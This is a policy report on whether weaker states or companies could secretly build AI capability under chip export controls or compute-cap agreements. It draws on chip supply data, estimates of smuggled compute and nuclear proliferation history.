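# Covert build-up of AI capability by weaker developers and states under compute restrictions

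## Compute, the limits on it and who is behind

A covert build-up of AI capability is an attempt by a company or a state to close the gap with a stronger rival while hiding the effort's existence, size, purpose, owner or progress. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run large AI models. Several groups of researchers have also drafted international agreements that would cap the computing power used for any one AI system. Both kinds of limit raise the worry that the restricted party will keep building in secret. How serious that worry is depends first on how much computing power AI development takes, who can get it, and how far behind the weaker party starts.

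### What the chips do

AI developers use compute, or processing power, for training, inference and research. Training sets a model's internal numbers by passing enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it. Inference is running a finished model for its users. Research covers running trials at various scales, producing artificial training data, testing ideas that mostly fail, and building whole models that the developer never releases.

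Research takes more compute than most outsiders expect. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of released models' final training runs with total R&D compute spending at OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclose that spending. The final runs accounted for less than a quarter of the spending at all three companies: 9.6 percent of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in 2024, 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure is shaky because about 40 percent of its training total is a guess at the cost of a single model. Without that model's family, the share drops to about 12 percent.

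A party short of chips can learn from the leader which ideas work and skip some of the experiments needed to find them. This should reduce the compute it needs, though Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to show whether followers really save compute this way. A party with enough chips for one big run but none for experiments has to get its ideas from elsewhere.

Serving users also takes a large share of compute. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI and produces most of the public numbers on them. In his 2025 essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares a country's compute to factory equipment. A country with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make it in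 volume or try many designs at once. Heim therefore expected Chinese models to match American ones that year while the United States kept its lead in deployment and in the breadth of its experiments. "Catching up" can mean having one model as good as the rival's or having the capacity to serve it widely and keep improving it, and the first takes far less compute than the second.

### Units, and a conversion to megawatts

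A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Training runs are measured in total FLOP and chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The largest training run in Epoch AI's public summary of its findings was for xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that several leading developers no longer disclose details such as model size and training time, so larger runs may exist.

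Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has become the common reference for comparing hardware. It performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a standard number format for training. Real training runs reach only part of that peak. At 35 percent of it, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for the main phase of training, 10,000 H100s perform about 3×10^23 FLOP a day. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than four and a half years on 10,000 H100s, or five and a half months on 100,000.

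Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, but a chip also has to fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, and Chinese chips fall further behind on these tasks. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists Huawei's Ascend 910C at about three quarters of the H100's peak speed, yet in tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek it delivered about 60 percent of the H100's performance. Counts in H100e therefore tend to overstate what a stock of Chinese chips can do.

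Electricity matters later in this report because a hidden data center still has to draw power. The chips in a cluster of 10,000 H100s draw 7 MW at their rated 700 watts each. By Epoch's rule of thumb, servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, to 14 MW for the whole facility. Newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch's median estimate of its computing power is 1.74 million H100e, or about 11 MW per 10,000 H100e. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, uses the round figure of 10 MW, which is good enough for most purposes.

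A party that relies on Huawei's current chips has about twice as much electricity to account for as one that uses Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of power for the computing equipment, excluding cooling, or 21 MW per 10,000 H100e. By comparison, xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 MW, and the power needs of the leading machines had been doubling every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

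### Why governments reach for chips

AI developers need data and ideas as much as they need chips, but governments can do little to restrict the spread of data or ideas. Ideas spread through publications and rumor. A competitor can also study how a finished model behaves, train on its outputs, or simply learn that something is possible and aim for it. Data sets can be copied without removing the original. Chips are easier to track because each one is in only one place at a time and has to be made, sold, shipped and plugged in, which leaves something to count at each step.

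Very few firms can make an AI chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the supply chain. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, and all but Huawei send their designs to a single manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The most expensive part of the finished chip is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and TSMC combines it with the processor in one package. The most advanced factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch the circuits onto silicon and are built only by the Dutch company ASML. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that control is feasible only because of this concentration. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data center, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

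A country cut off from the chip supply chain cannot quickly build its own. New manufacturing capacity takes years even for established chipmakers, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. China has put heavy state support behind the attempt, but Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that fewer than half of the advanced chips made by SMIC, its leading manufacturer, worked, compared with about 90 percent at TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Memory is the tightest constraint, but not the only one. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

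A party that relies on chips it already has also falls behind over time. Developers stop using a leading chip for frontier models about four years after its release, by Epoch's median. World computing capacity also grew 2.6-fold in a year by the measure in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a party that held a tenth of the world total and added nothing would hold about 4 percent a year later.

The same concentration that makes the restrictions easier to enforce also means that a single lapse can let through a large amount of computing power. Heim describes how TSMC, through a Chinese intermediary, produced about 3 million chip dies (bare pieces of silicon) for Huawei in breach of the American rules, enough to match the computing power of about a million H100s.

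### Two kinds of limit

Limits on compute come about in two ways, and secrecy plays a different part in each.

One kind of restriction is a stronger state's own export controls on chips, such as those the United States applies to China. China has not agreed to these controls, so a Chinese company that trains a model on the chips it has breaks no promise and can do so openly. It does have reason to hide any hardware it obtained by a forbidden route, and perhaps the total amount it has. The United States has no treaty right to inspect a data center in China and has to rely on sellers, customs records and intelligence. Heim thinks the controls impose costs and delay but do not create absolute barriers. The race continues in the meantime, so the weaker party has to gain on a rival whose own stock of chips is growing.

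In the other setting, rivals agree on limits and one of them may cheat. No such agreement is in force. Draft agreements usually rely on a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above ceilings ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The parties would declare their chips and accept checks on them. A secret project above the ceiling would breach the agreement, and the party running it need not be the weaker one. Verifiers would have to prevent forbidden work on declared chips, ensure that every new chip enters a monitored facility, and find undeclared chips.

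In an open race, a hidden stock of 10,000 H100e would count for almost nothing, since it is about 0.6 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It could matter much more under an agreement, because rivals would have stopped at the ceiling. At 3×10^23 FLOP a day, the 10,000 chips would pass a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under four days and one of 10^25 in about a month, but they would take nine years to reach one of 10^27. The danger from a small secret stock therefore depends a good deal on where negotiators set the ceiling and on whether it stays there as methods improve.

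### Who is behind, and by how much

In most of the literature, China is the weaker party and the United States the stronger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated on October 27, 2026, that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Six months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had put China's share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025.

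The April and October estimates differ because they measure different things, not because China's share doubled in between. The April estimate covers what Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips, while the October one uses customs and production data to work out where the hardware went. The April figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100e and a lawful Chinese stock of a little over 1 million. Epoch's range for chips smuggled through 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and adding these would put China's share at very roughly 7 to 13 percent. Neither estimate counts the compute that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, which American rules generally permit, as Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling.

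Even that range is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data on AI computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures in that data as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and because China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Nearly all of these numbers also come from one institute, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Heim estimated in 2025 that the United States had roughly ten times China's compute, and the October shares give a ratio of about seven, but the methods differ too much to infer a trend.

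Dozens of developers also divide China's chips among them, so no one can use the whole national share at once. The Horinger site has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A government might pool its companies' chips, though it would have trouble doing so quietly. A country's share of results can still be larger than its share of compute. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China.

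Middle powers, meaning states with real technical capacity but far fewer resources than the United States or China, start with much less compute. All countries other than those two share about 18 percent of the world's compute. Some middle powers have influence through the chip supply chain, since the Netherlands is home to ASML and South Korea to two of the three memory makers. Middle powers matter more under an agreement than in an open race, because more states become able to violate the agreement as the compute needed to do so falls.

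The weaker party can also be a company. Epoch estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e (90 percent interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers it covers, had 615,000 (551,000 to 700,000). OpenAI alone was therefore probably using more compute than all Chinese companies combined lawfully owned. MiniMax was spending $141 million, about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's research budget. American companies are limited by money and a worldwide shortage of chips, and they hide information from competitors as a matter of ordinary commercial secrecy. Many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also rent nearly all of their compute, so at least one other company, the cloud provider, knows how much they have.

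## What makes a build-up covert, and the strategies states have used

A build-up of AI capability is covert if the party behind it deliberately hides its existence, size, purpose, owner or progress from a rival or an inspector. A state that runs a secret data center hides the effort's existence. A company that reports only half of its chips hides the size. If it trains a forbidden model on machines it has declared for weather forecasting, it hides the purpose. If it rents machines through a front company, it hides the owner. Even a laboratory that everyone knows about can hide its progress by keeping its best results secret.

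What inspectors have to look for depends on what a party hides. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, divide possible breaches of a future agreement into unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. Inspectors have to locate an unauthorized data center, but an unauthorized run can take place in a building they already visit, where the difficulty is working out what the chips are doing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI governance can learn from arms control, adds the case of a run split among several firms or countries. Inspectors may know about every site and still have trouble connecting the pieces and determining whose run it was.

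In a covert build-up, a developer or state hides its work because it expects that rivals who knew about it would respond by cutting off supplies, enforcing a rule, attacking the site or speeding up their own work. Nearly every AI company keeps secrets, but ordinarily it does so to stop competitors from copying its methods. Few people would call a developer's silence about model size or training time a covert build-up, since the company, its products and its ambitions are public. The distinction isn't sharp, because commercial competitors also speed up when they learn what the others are doing.

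A party can also gain ground without hiding anything. It can catch up openly, as a Chinese developer does when it trains on lawfully bought chips and publishes the model. Or it can keep an option open by gathering the chips, power and engineers for a large project without starting it. It may gather these in public, and may even want the rival to notice.

### Cases near the edge

Suppose a company buys 20,000 advanced chips, and a year later the seller's government bans such sales. This is open stockpiling, because the purchase was legal, the seller has a record of it, and the company breaks no promise by keeping the chips. It becomes covert if the company then conceals where the chips are or how many still work, so that a rival underestimates what it can do. If an agreement later requires the parties to declare their chips, an owner who leaves these off the list is hiding them, even though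 the chips haven't moved and the original purchase was lawful.

An unreleased internal model is harder to classify. A developer may hold a model back for reasons of research, cost or caution, and a foreign rival has no general right to hear about it. Such a model is part of a covert build-up if the developer had a duty to report the training run, or if it keeps the model back so that a stronger rival will think it further behind than it is. Outsiders can check whether a duty existed but can only guess at a motive, so in an open race such cases will usually remain disputed. An agreement could settle many of them. Under the one Daley uses as a test case, the United States and China may train models of any size but must declare large runs in advance and accept monitoring, so an undeclared large run would be a violation purely because it was secret.

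A state can hide the size of its computing capacity by no longer publishing figures on it, but the missing figures are weak evidence of a covert build-up. Governments drop statistics for many reasons, including embarrassment and a general tightening of security. Missing figures suggest a hidden build-up only when combined with other evidence, such as chip imports that keep rising while the known data centers stay the same. If an agreement required the figures, withholding them would be a breach whatever the reason.

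A firm that rents computers abroad in its own name is catching up openly, and the cloud provider knows who its customer is. The usual estimates of national compute stocks leave out rented compute, but that doesn't make the rental covert, because nobody has tried to hide it. The same contract becomes covert when an intermediary signs it to keep the provider, or the provider's government, from learning who is using the machines.

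Daley points out that more efficient training could let a run that stays under an agreed compute threshold produce a system the threshold was supposed to prevent. A developer that declares such a run and its result has hidden nothing. The other parties would have as much cause for alarm as if it had cheated, but they would need to lower the threshold, because better inspections would not help.

### How states have gone after nuclear weapons

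The best-documented secret build-ups are nuclear. Most scholars of the spread of nuclear weapons have asked why states want them. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) asks how states try to get them and distinguishes four strategies. A hedger develops the means to build a weapon without deciding to build one. A sprinter tries to build one as fast as possible. A sheltered pursuer works under the protection of a great power that could stop the program but chooses not to. A hider works in secret. Narang's 2022 book, *Seeking the Bomb*, expands the theory and divides hedging into three types.

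*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), a review of the book, sets out the theory as a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Does the state face an acute threat to its security? Has a great power formally guaranteed its protection? Do its politicians agree on wanting the bomb? Could outsiders stop it by force or economic pressure? If so, does a great power have reasons to shield it? The table below gives the answers that lead to each strategy, with examples and outcomes reported in two other accounts of the book, MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* and *Seeking The Bomb* (Switzer, 2024), a review in a military journal.

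| Strategy | When Narang expects a state to choose it | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hedging | No acute threat | Argentina, Brazil | Technology in place, no bomb |
| Insurance hedging | Acute threat, but a great power guarantees its security | Japan, West Germany | No bomb while the guarantee holds |
| Hard hedging | Acute threat, no guarantee, no agreement at home | Sweden, Switzerland | Both gave up by the late 1960s |
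| Sprinting | Agreement at home, and outsiders can't stop it | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | All six succeeded |
| Sheltered pursuit | Outsiders could stop it, but a great power shields it | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | All three succeeded |
| Hiding | Outsiders could stop it, and nobody shields it | South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Syria | One success in ten attempts |

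Hedgers want others to know about their capability, while hiders want to keep theirs secret. Japan has a large civilian nuclear industry, and whenever its surroundings become more dangerous, Japanese leaders mention in public that they could build a bomb. The United States then reaffirms its promise to protect Japan. This kind of hedge works only if the ally knows about it. A hider, in Narang's account, expects violent consequences if anyone finds out.

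Sheltered pursuers depend on good timing. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help more than it wanted to stop Pakistan's weapons program. Switzer concludes that the United States and China could have stopped all three sheltered programs. Relying on a patron with other priorities has worked far better than secrecy for weak states seeking nuclear weapons.

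By MIT's count, at least 29 states have made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build them and 10 succeeded. Six of the successful states were sprinters, three were sheltered pursuers, and one, South Africa, was a hider. This comparison probably makes hiding look less effective than it is, because states hide when they are weak and have no protector, and such states might have done no better by racing in the open.

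The number of successes also depends on which states count as hiders, and including North Korea doubles it. IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), an earlier profile of Narang, describes North Korea as a state whose secretive program succeeded, whereas Narang's book attributes that success to Chinese protection.

Narang reports that his model correctly predicts more than 85 percent of the historical cases. But he developed it by studying those same cases, so the figure measures how well the model fits the past and is much weaker evidence of how well it would predict new cases. Switzer regards it as a rule of thumb with two weak points. First, the theory starts with a state that has already decided to pursue nuclear weapons, typically because it feels threatened, yet one of its variables is whether the state faces a threat. Second, it considers whether the state has a formal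 defense treaty rather than whether the state believes its protector would fight, which is what matters to the state. Shaw adds that Narang studied only states that had considered the bomb, so the theory can't explain why most states never did.

Shaw sums up a generation of research as finding that nothing stops a state determined to acquire nuclear weapons, yet nine of ten hiders failed. One possible explanation is that delay gives a state's politics time to change. Narang advises outsiders to aim for this by slowing the program and widening domestic disagreements about whether to have one. But it is also easy, in hindsight, to call the states that succeeded "determined".

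### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa hid the purpose and progress of its nuclear program better than the program's existence. In August 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from the United States and other governments but continued the program. In 1981, Foreign Minister Pik Botha told American leaders that his country's nuclear "capacities" were growing, yet the United States still had little concrete information about the work. South Africa had six bombs by the end of the 1980s, although neither superpower had wanted it to have them. It dismantled them around 1990 and disclosed this publicly in March 1993. Narang credits the program's success to South Africa's skill in obscuring what its enrichment facilities could do and to its location in the Southern Hemisphere, where American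 surveillance was poor.

Iraq openly bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981. For the next ten years Iraq worked in secret on enriching uranium. Some of that work took place at Tuwaitha, a site that international inspectors visited regularly to check the material Iraq had declared. Much of the effort went into an old method that used a lot of electricity and that the Americans had dropped after the Second World War. Iraq chose it partly because it could make more of the equipment itself. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition defeated it early in 1991. Inspectors with new powers then uncovered the program, which had not produced a bomb.

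Iraq kept its weapons program hidden fairly well. Foreign governments had suspicions, as they did about South Africa, but outsiders took a decade to understand how much Iraq was doing, and they learned it because Iraq lost a war over something else. Ten years was still not enough for Iraq to finish, partly because secrecy slowed the work. Narang told IndraStra that hiding a weapons program forces inefficiencies into it and gives other states time to find it.

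Syria came much closer to completing its main facility, an above-ground reactor of North Korean design. Narang estimates that it was within weeks of being finished when Israeli jets bombed it in 2007. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for another seventeen years. Narang thinks leaders who hide programs often expect to lose only the program if it is discovered. If so, the threat of discovery deters them less than an outsider might suppose.

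### The same path with chips

By Narang's criteria, the party with the most reason to hide a whole AI project would be a state that badly wants frontier AI, has no patron and could not withstand outside pressure. China is a sprinter by these criteria, because other states can slow it down but can hardly stop it by force. It would build mostly in the open, apart from any smuggled hardware. A middle power with a strong ally and access to that ally's chips would hedge.

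Under an international agreement, even a great power that nobody could stop by force might conceal a breach, because an open breach would free its rival to start building again. Narang's questions don't cover this kind of hider.

A state can also move from one strategy to another. Narang describes the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as one of the few instruments that have pushed a state back from hiding to hedging. A patient party could move in the opposite direction, from hedging to hiding to sprinting. Applied to AI, this sequence suggests four phases, which help identify where such an effort would be vulnerable but don't describe any known program.

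The party would begin by building capacity lawfully. It would buy the chips it can legally buy, build data centers, train engineers and run ordinary commercial services. This would give it a normal reason to own the chips and experience in making thousands of them work together, which it wouldn't get from smuggling hardware alone. Almost all of this activity would be visible in purchase records, buildings, power contracts and published research. Tighter export controls or a shortage of money or customers could end this phase.

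The party would then hold back or disperse some of its chips, so that its rival underestimates how many it has. This gives it a reserve, but idle chips earn nothing and still age. A chip left idle for two years loses about half of its useful life at the frontier. Outsiders might notice that a country's known data centers hold fewer chips than it imported, and someone who helped move the chips could talk. In many countries the chips belong to companies, whose owners would rather make money with them than keep them in reserve for the government.

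The party would next use its reserve of chips in secret, first for experiments and then for training. In this phase it gains capability that its rival doesn't know about. The work also becomes easier to detect, because the chips now draw power and give off heat, and more staff have to keep the secret. Secrecy hinders the work most in this phase, because a hidden team can't recruit openly, call in a supplier's engineers or learn from millions of users. Discovery could end the work, and in an open race the rival's progress could make it pointless before anyone discovers it.

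How long the party would have to stay hidden depends on what it is trying to train. With 10,000 H100s, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in a month, far less than Iraq's ten years, but that covers only one successful run. If the final run uses less than a quarter of the research compute, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the same chips would need at least four months for the run and the research behind it. Borrowing the leader's ideas would shorten this somewhat, but assembling the site would take far longer.

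In the last phase the party expands, because a secret system can't attract customers or impress rivals. It can announce a model as good as the leader's and start selling it, or it can sprint, putting all its chips, declared and hidden, into one large effort in the hope of finishing before anyone reacts. Either way it gains scale but gives up most of its secrecy, so expanding makes sense only when the rival can no longer do much about it. Even then, the party may have too few chips to serve the model widely. A military or intelligence service might be content to use the system in secret and never enter this phase.

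A government could also change its mind at any point. According to Switzer, Sweden and Switzerland stopped because they couldn't settle whether the bomb would make them safer, not because of technical failure or foreign interference. South Africa gave up its bombs after it had finished building them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI chips serve lawful and forbidden purposes equally well. Daley draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missiles in silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed in place and has one use, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A cluster of AI chips is a large industrial installation, like a silo, and uses a lot of power, but it has many uses, like a fermenter. The same machines may run commercial products in the morning and a military program in the afternoon.

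Nuclear technology is also dual-use, which is why Japan can hedge with power stations. But a state has to enrich ordinary reactor fuel much further before it can make a bomb from it, and inspectors can look for that extra work. Chips need no such conversion, so the owner of an AI project can hide its purpose more easily than a state can hide the purpose of a nuclear program, and has less need to hide the building.

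Plutonium and highly enriched uranium last for as long as any government is likely to want them, so a state can accumulate them slowly in secret and lose little by waiting. A hidden stock of chips loses value over time, although better training methods counter this by letting the same chips produce a more capable system. In an open race, the leader can apply those methods to a much larger stock, so a developer that waits in secret tends to fall further behind. If an agreement froze frontier capability, old chips would keep more of their value, and better methods would reduce the number of chips needed to reach the frontier.

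Nuclear knowledge spread between states, as Syria's North Korean reactor shows, but ideas spread faster in AI. Although a hidden team can't publish, it can read what others publish and study the models they release. This makes up for some of the inefficiency that slowed covert nuclear programs. A secret discovery may not stay exclusive for long, because other developers are working on the same problems.

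A test explosion shows a nuclear state, and everyone else, that its program has worked. AI has no equivalent, though nuclear progress can be hard to judge too. South Africa built its arsenal without testing a bomb, and scholars can't measure how close a state is to having one. Shaw quotes Scott Sagan, another proliferation specialist, who concluded that any general measure of this kind "is likely to be a chimera."

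The more important difference is that a handful of bombs can protect a state even if its enemy has thousands, while a model two years behind the frontier may be of little use in an open race. A weaker party in AI therefore has no obvious point at which it has enough and can stop hiding. Daley raises the possibility that a large enough lead in frontier AI would give a lasting and decisive advantage. There would then be a point at which a party had enough, and the side that expected to reach it first would have little interest in letting anyone monitor its work.

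Nuclear and AI programs differ too much for the one-in-ten record of states that hid nuclear programs to serve as the odds for AI, but the logic behind that record applies better. A hidden program succeeds if it produces something valuable before others find it and can take it away, and every precaution that makes discovery less likely is liable to add to the time required.

### The claim in five premises

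For a weaker party to catch up in secret, five things have to be true of the same project.

1. **The inputs can be had.** The party can obtain enough chips, power, data, methods and skilled people, and can get at least some of them without its rival's knowledge.
2. **A small stock yields real capability.** A number of chips small enough to hide can train a system that matters, and can also support the experiments that lead up to it.
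3. **Restrictions do not slow it too much.** The party gains on the frontier, or passes the ceiling an agreement has set, before its hardware is out of date. Iraq stumbled on the nuclear version of this premise, because its secret held for a decade and it still had no bomb.
4. **It stays hidden long enough.** The secret has to last until the capability is in hand. Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to detect a breach before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, so this premise holds wherever inspectors fail to meet that standard. Syria's reactor fell just short of it.
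5. **Discovery does not undo it.** Once the rival knows, the party keeps most of what it has gained. AI may be easier than nuclear weapons in this respect, because a trained model can be copied in a way that a reactor cannot. A regime that finds a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning", in Daley's words.

The claim can be unlikely even if each premise is plausible. If each of the five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it hold, the claim has about a 33 percent chance. At 60 percent each, the chance falls to about 8 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the real chances depend on the size of the project. Having more chips makes it easier to train a capable system but harder to stay hidden. A smaller site leaves fewer traces but has to run for longer.

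The weakest premise also depends on the setting. It is probably the one about speed if there is an open race, and the one about staying hidden if there is an agreement.

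## How many AI chips could be held out of sight

A secret project needs chips first, and rivals watch chips more closely than any other input. Chinese companies can get them in four ways: buying from foreign firms within the rules, buying from smugglers, using chips made in China, or renting chips in data centers abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, gives an estimate for each in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

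| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The ranges are wider where the records are worse. Nvidia and AMD publish accounts that show roughly what they sold to China, and analysts can work out much of China's own production from company reports. But none of the four largest American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and smugglers publish no records. A second ChinaTalk article worked backward from what Chinese models need for training and for serving users, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two writers compared numbers only after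 they had finished, but the second says the estimate involved a lot of guesswork and that both may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Lawfully bought chips are the easiest to count and make a poor secret reserve. Almost half of their computing power is in the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has only about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed. The H20 is good for serving users but much worse for training. A100s and A800s, whose design dates from 2020, add about 100,000 H100e. The best training chips in the lawful stock are about 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia sold to China until October 2023. The United States has approved the sale of about 880,000 newer chips, which would improve this stock if the sales go through.

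Rivals know the total number of chips but not where each one is. If an owner took a few thousand H800s offline, no seller's accounts would show it.

### Two counts of the smuggled chips

Smuggled chips fit the definition of hidden compute best, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to count them. Every smuggled chip has to leave lawful supply and then reach a user in China, so Epoch makes two estimates of the same total, one from the chips leaving lawful supply and one from the chips reaching users in China. Both estimates use a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input.

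The supply-side estimate starts with a list of alleged chip diversions in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. The list excludes attempts known to have failed. It totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of that, and most of the others involve a few thousand chips or fewer.

Epoch then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers were diverted to China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also applies a general discount, with a median of 20 percent, for inaccurate reporting.

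The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch's median estimate of this share is 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60. The result is a median of about 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate matters more than anything else in this calculation. Epoch's medians imply that about 130,000 H100e of the alleged diversions were real and reached China, since that is a quarter of 530,000. Holding that amount fixed gives a rough idea of how the total moves:

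| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

Nobody has measured what share of smuggled chips is detected. Epoch based its median estimate partly on research into tax evasion, where about 25 percent is detected, and corporate fraud, where the share is 33 percent. It expects the rate for chips to be higher than for drugs, because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can use the paperwork to reconstruct earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the records of a chip's movements are usually spread across several countries, while tax inspectors work with records in their own.

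The method's estimate also rises when investigators uncover a diversion nobody had reported, even though the true total hasn't changed. If they find one of 50,000 H100e, the estimate rises by 200,000 at a fixed detection rate of 25 percent, although those chips were already part of the undetected remainder. An analyst should raise the detection rate as well, but it is hard to tell from the new case by how much. ChinaTalk ran into a version of this problem when the Supermicro allegations became public and its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

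The second count starts with dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The two low figures give a total of fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and the two high figures give 1.8 million. The simulation produces a much narrower range because it rarely combines two extreme values. Epoch also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, and raises the total to cover the rest. This count gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

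The combined estimate, which averages the two counts with more weight on the first, is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end of this interval is higher than the low end of either count. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. These counts both draw on press investigations and share several cases, so the true range is probably somewhat wider than Epoch's.

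Other estimates are close to Epoch's but not independent of it. Grunewald and Fist at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and added its own for 2025. Epoch modeled its dealer count on the CNAS one. Epoch's total in H100e is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch assumes a newer mix of chips. The gap is smaller in number of chips, with 466,000 for Epoch and 378,000 for ChinaTalk.

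Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices Epoch assumes for the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by those alone. The first count may already include some of this hardware, so adding the two could count it twice. China's customs service recorded the imports, which suggests the sellers had more reason to hide the trade than the buyers did.

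Searches of public documents find very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips bought by universities and research institutes over about six months, and 50 suspicious shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The shipments are worth about half a percent of the value that prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case alone, so a rival that relied on open records would miss nearly all of the trade.

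Governments know of more cases than the public does. Epoch AI notes that American officials put a hold on shipments to the buyer in the Supermicro case long before the indictment became public. A detection rate calculated from published cases is therefore a minimum for what American intelligence and law enforcement have detected.

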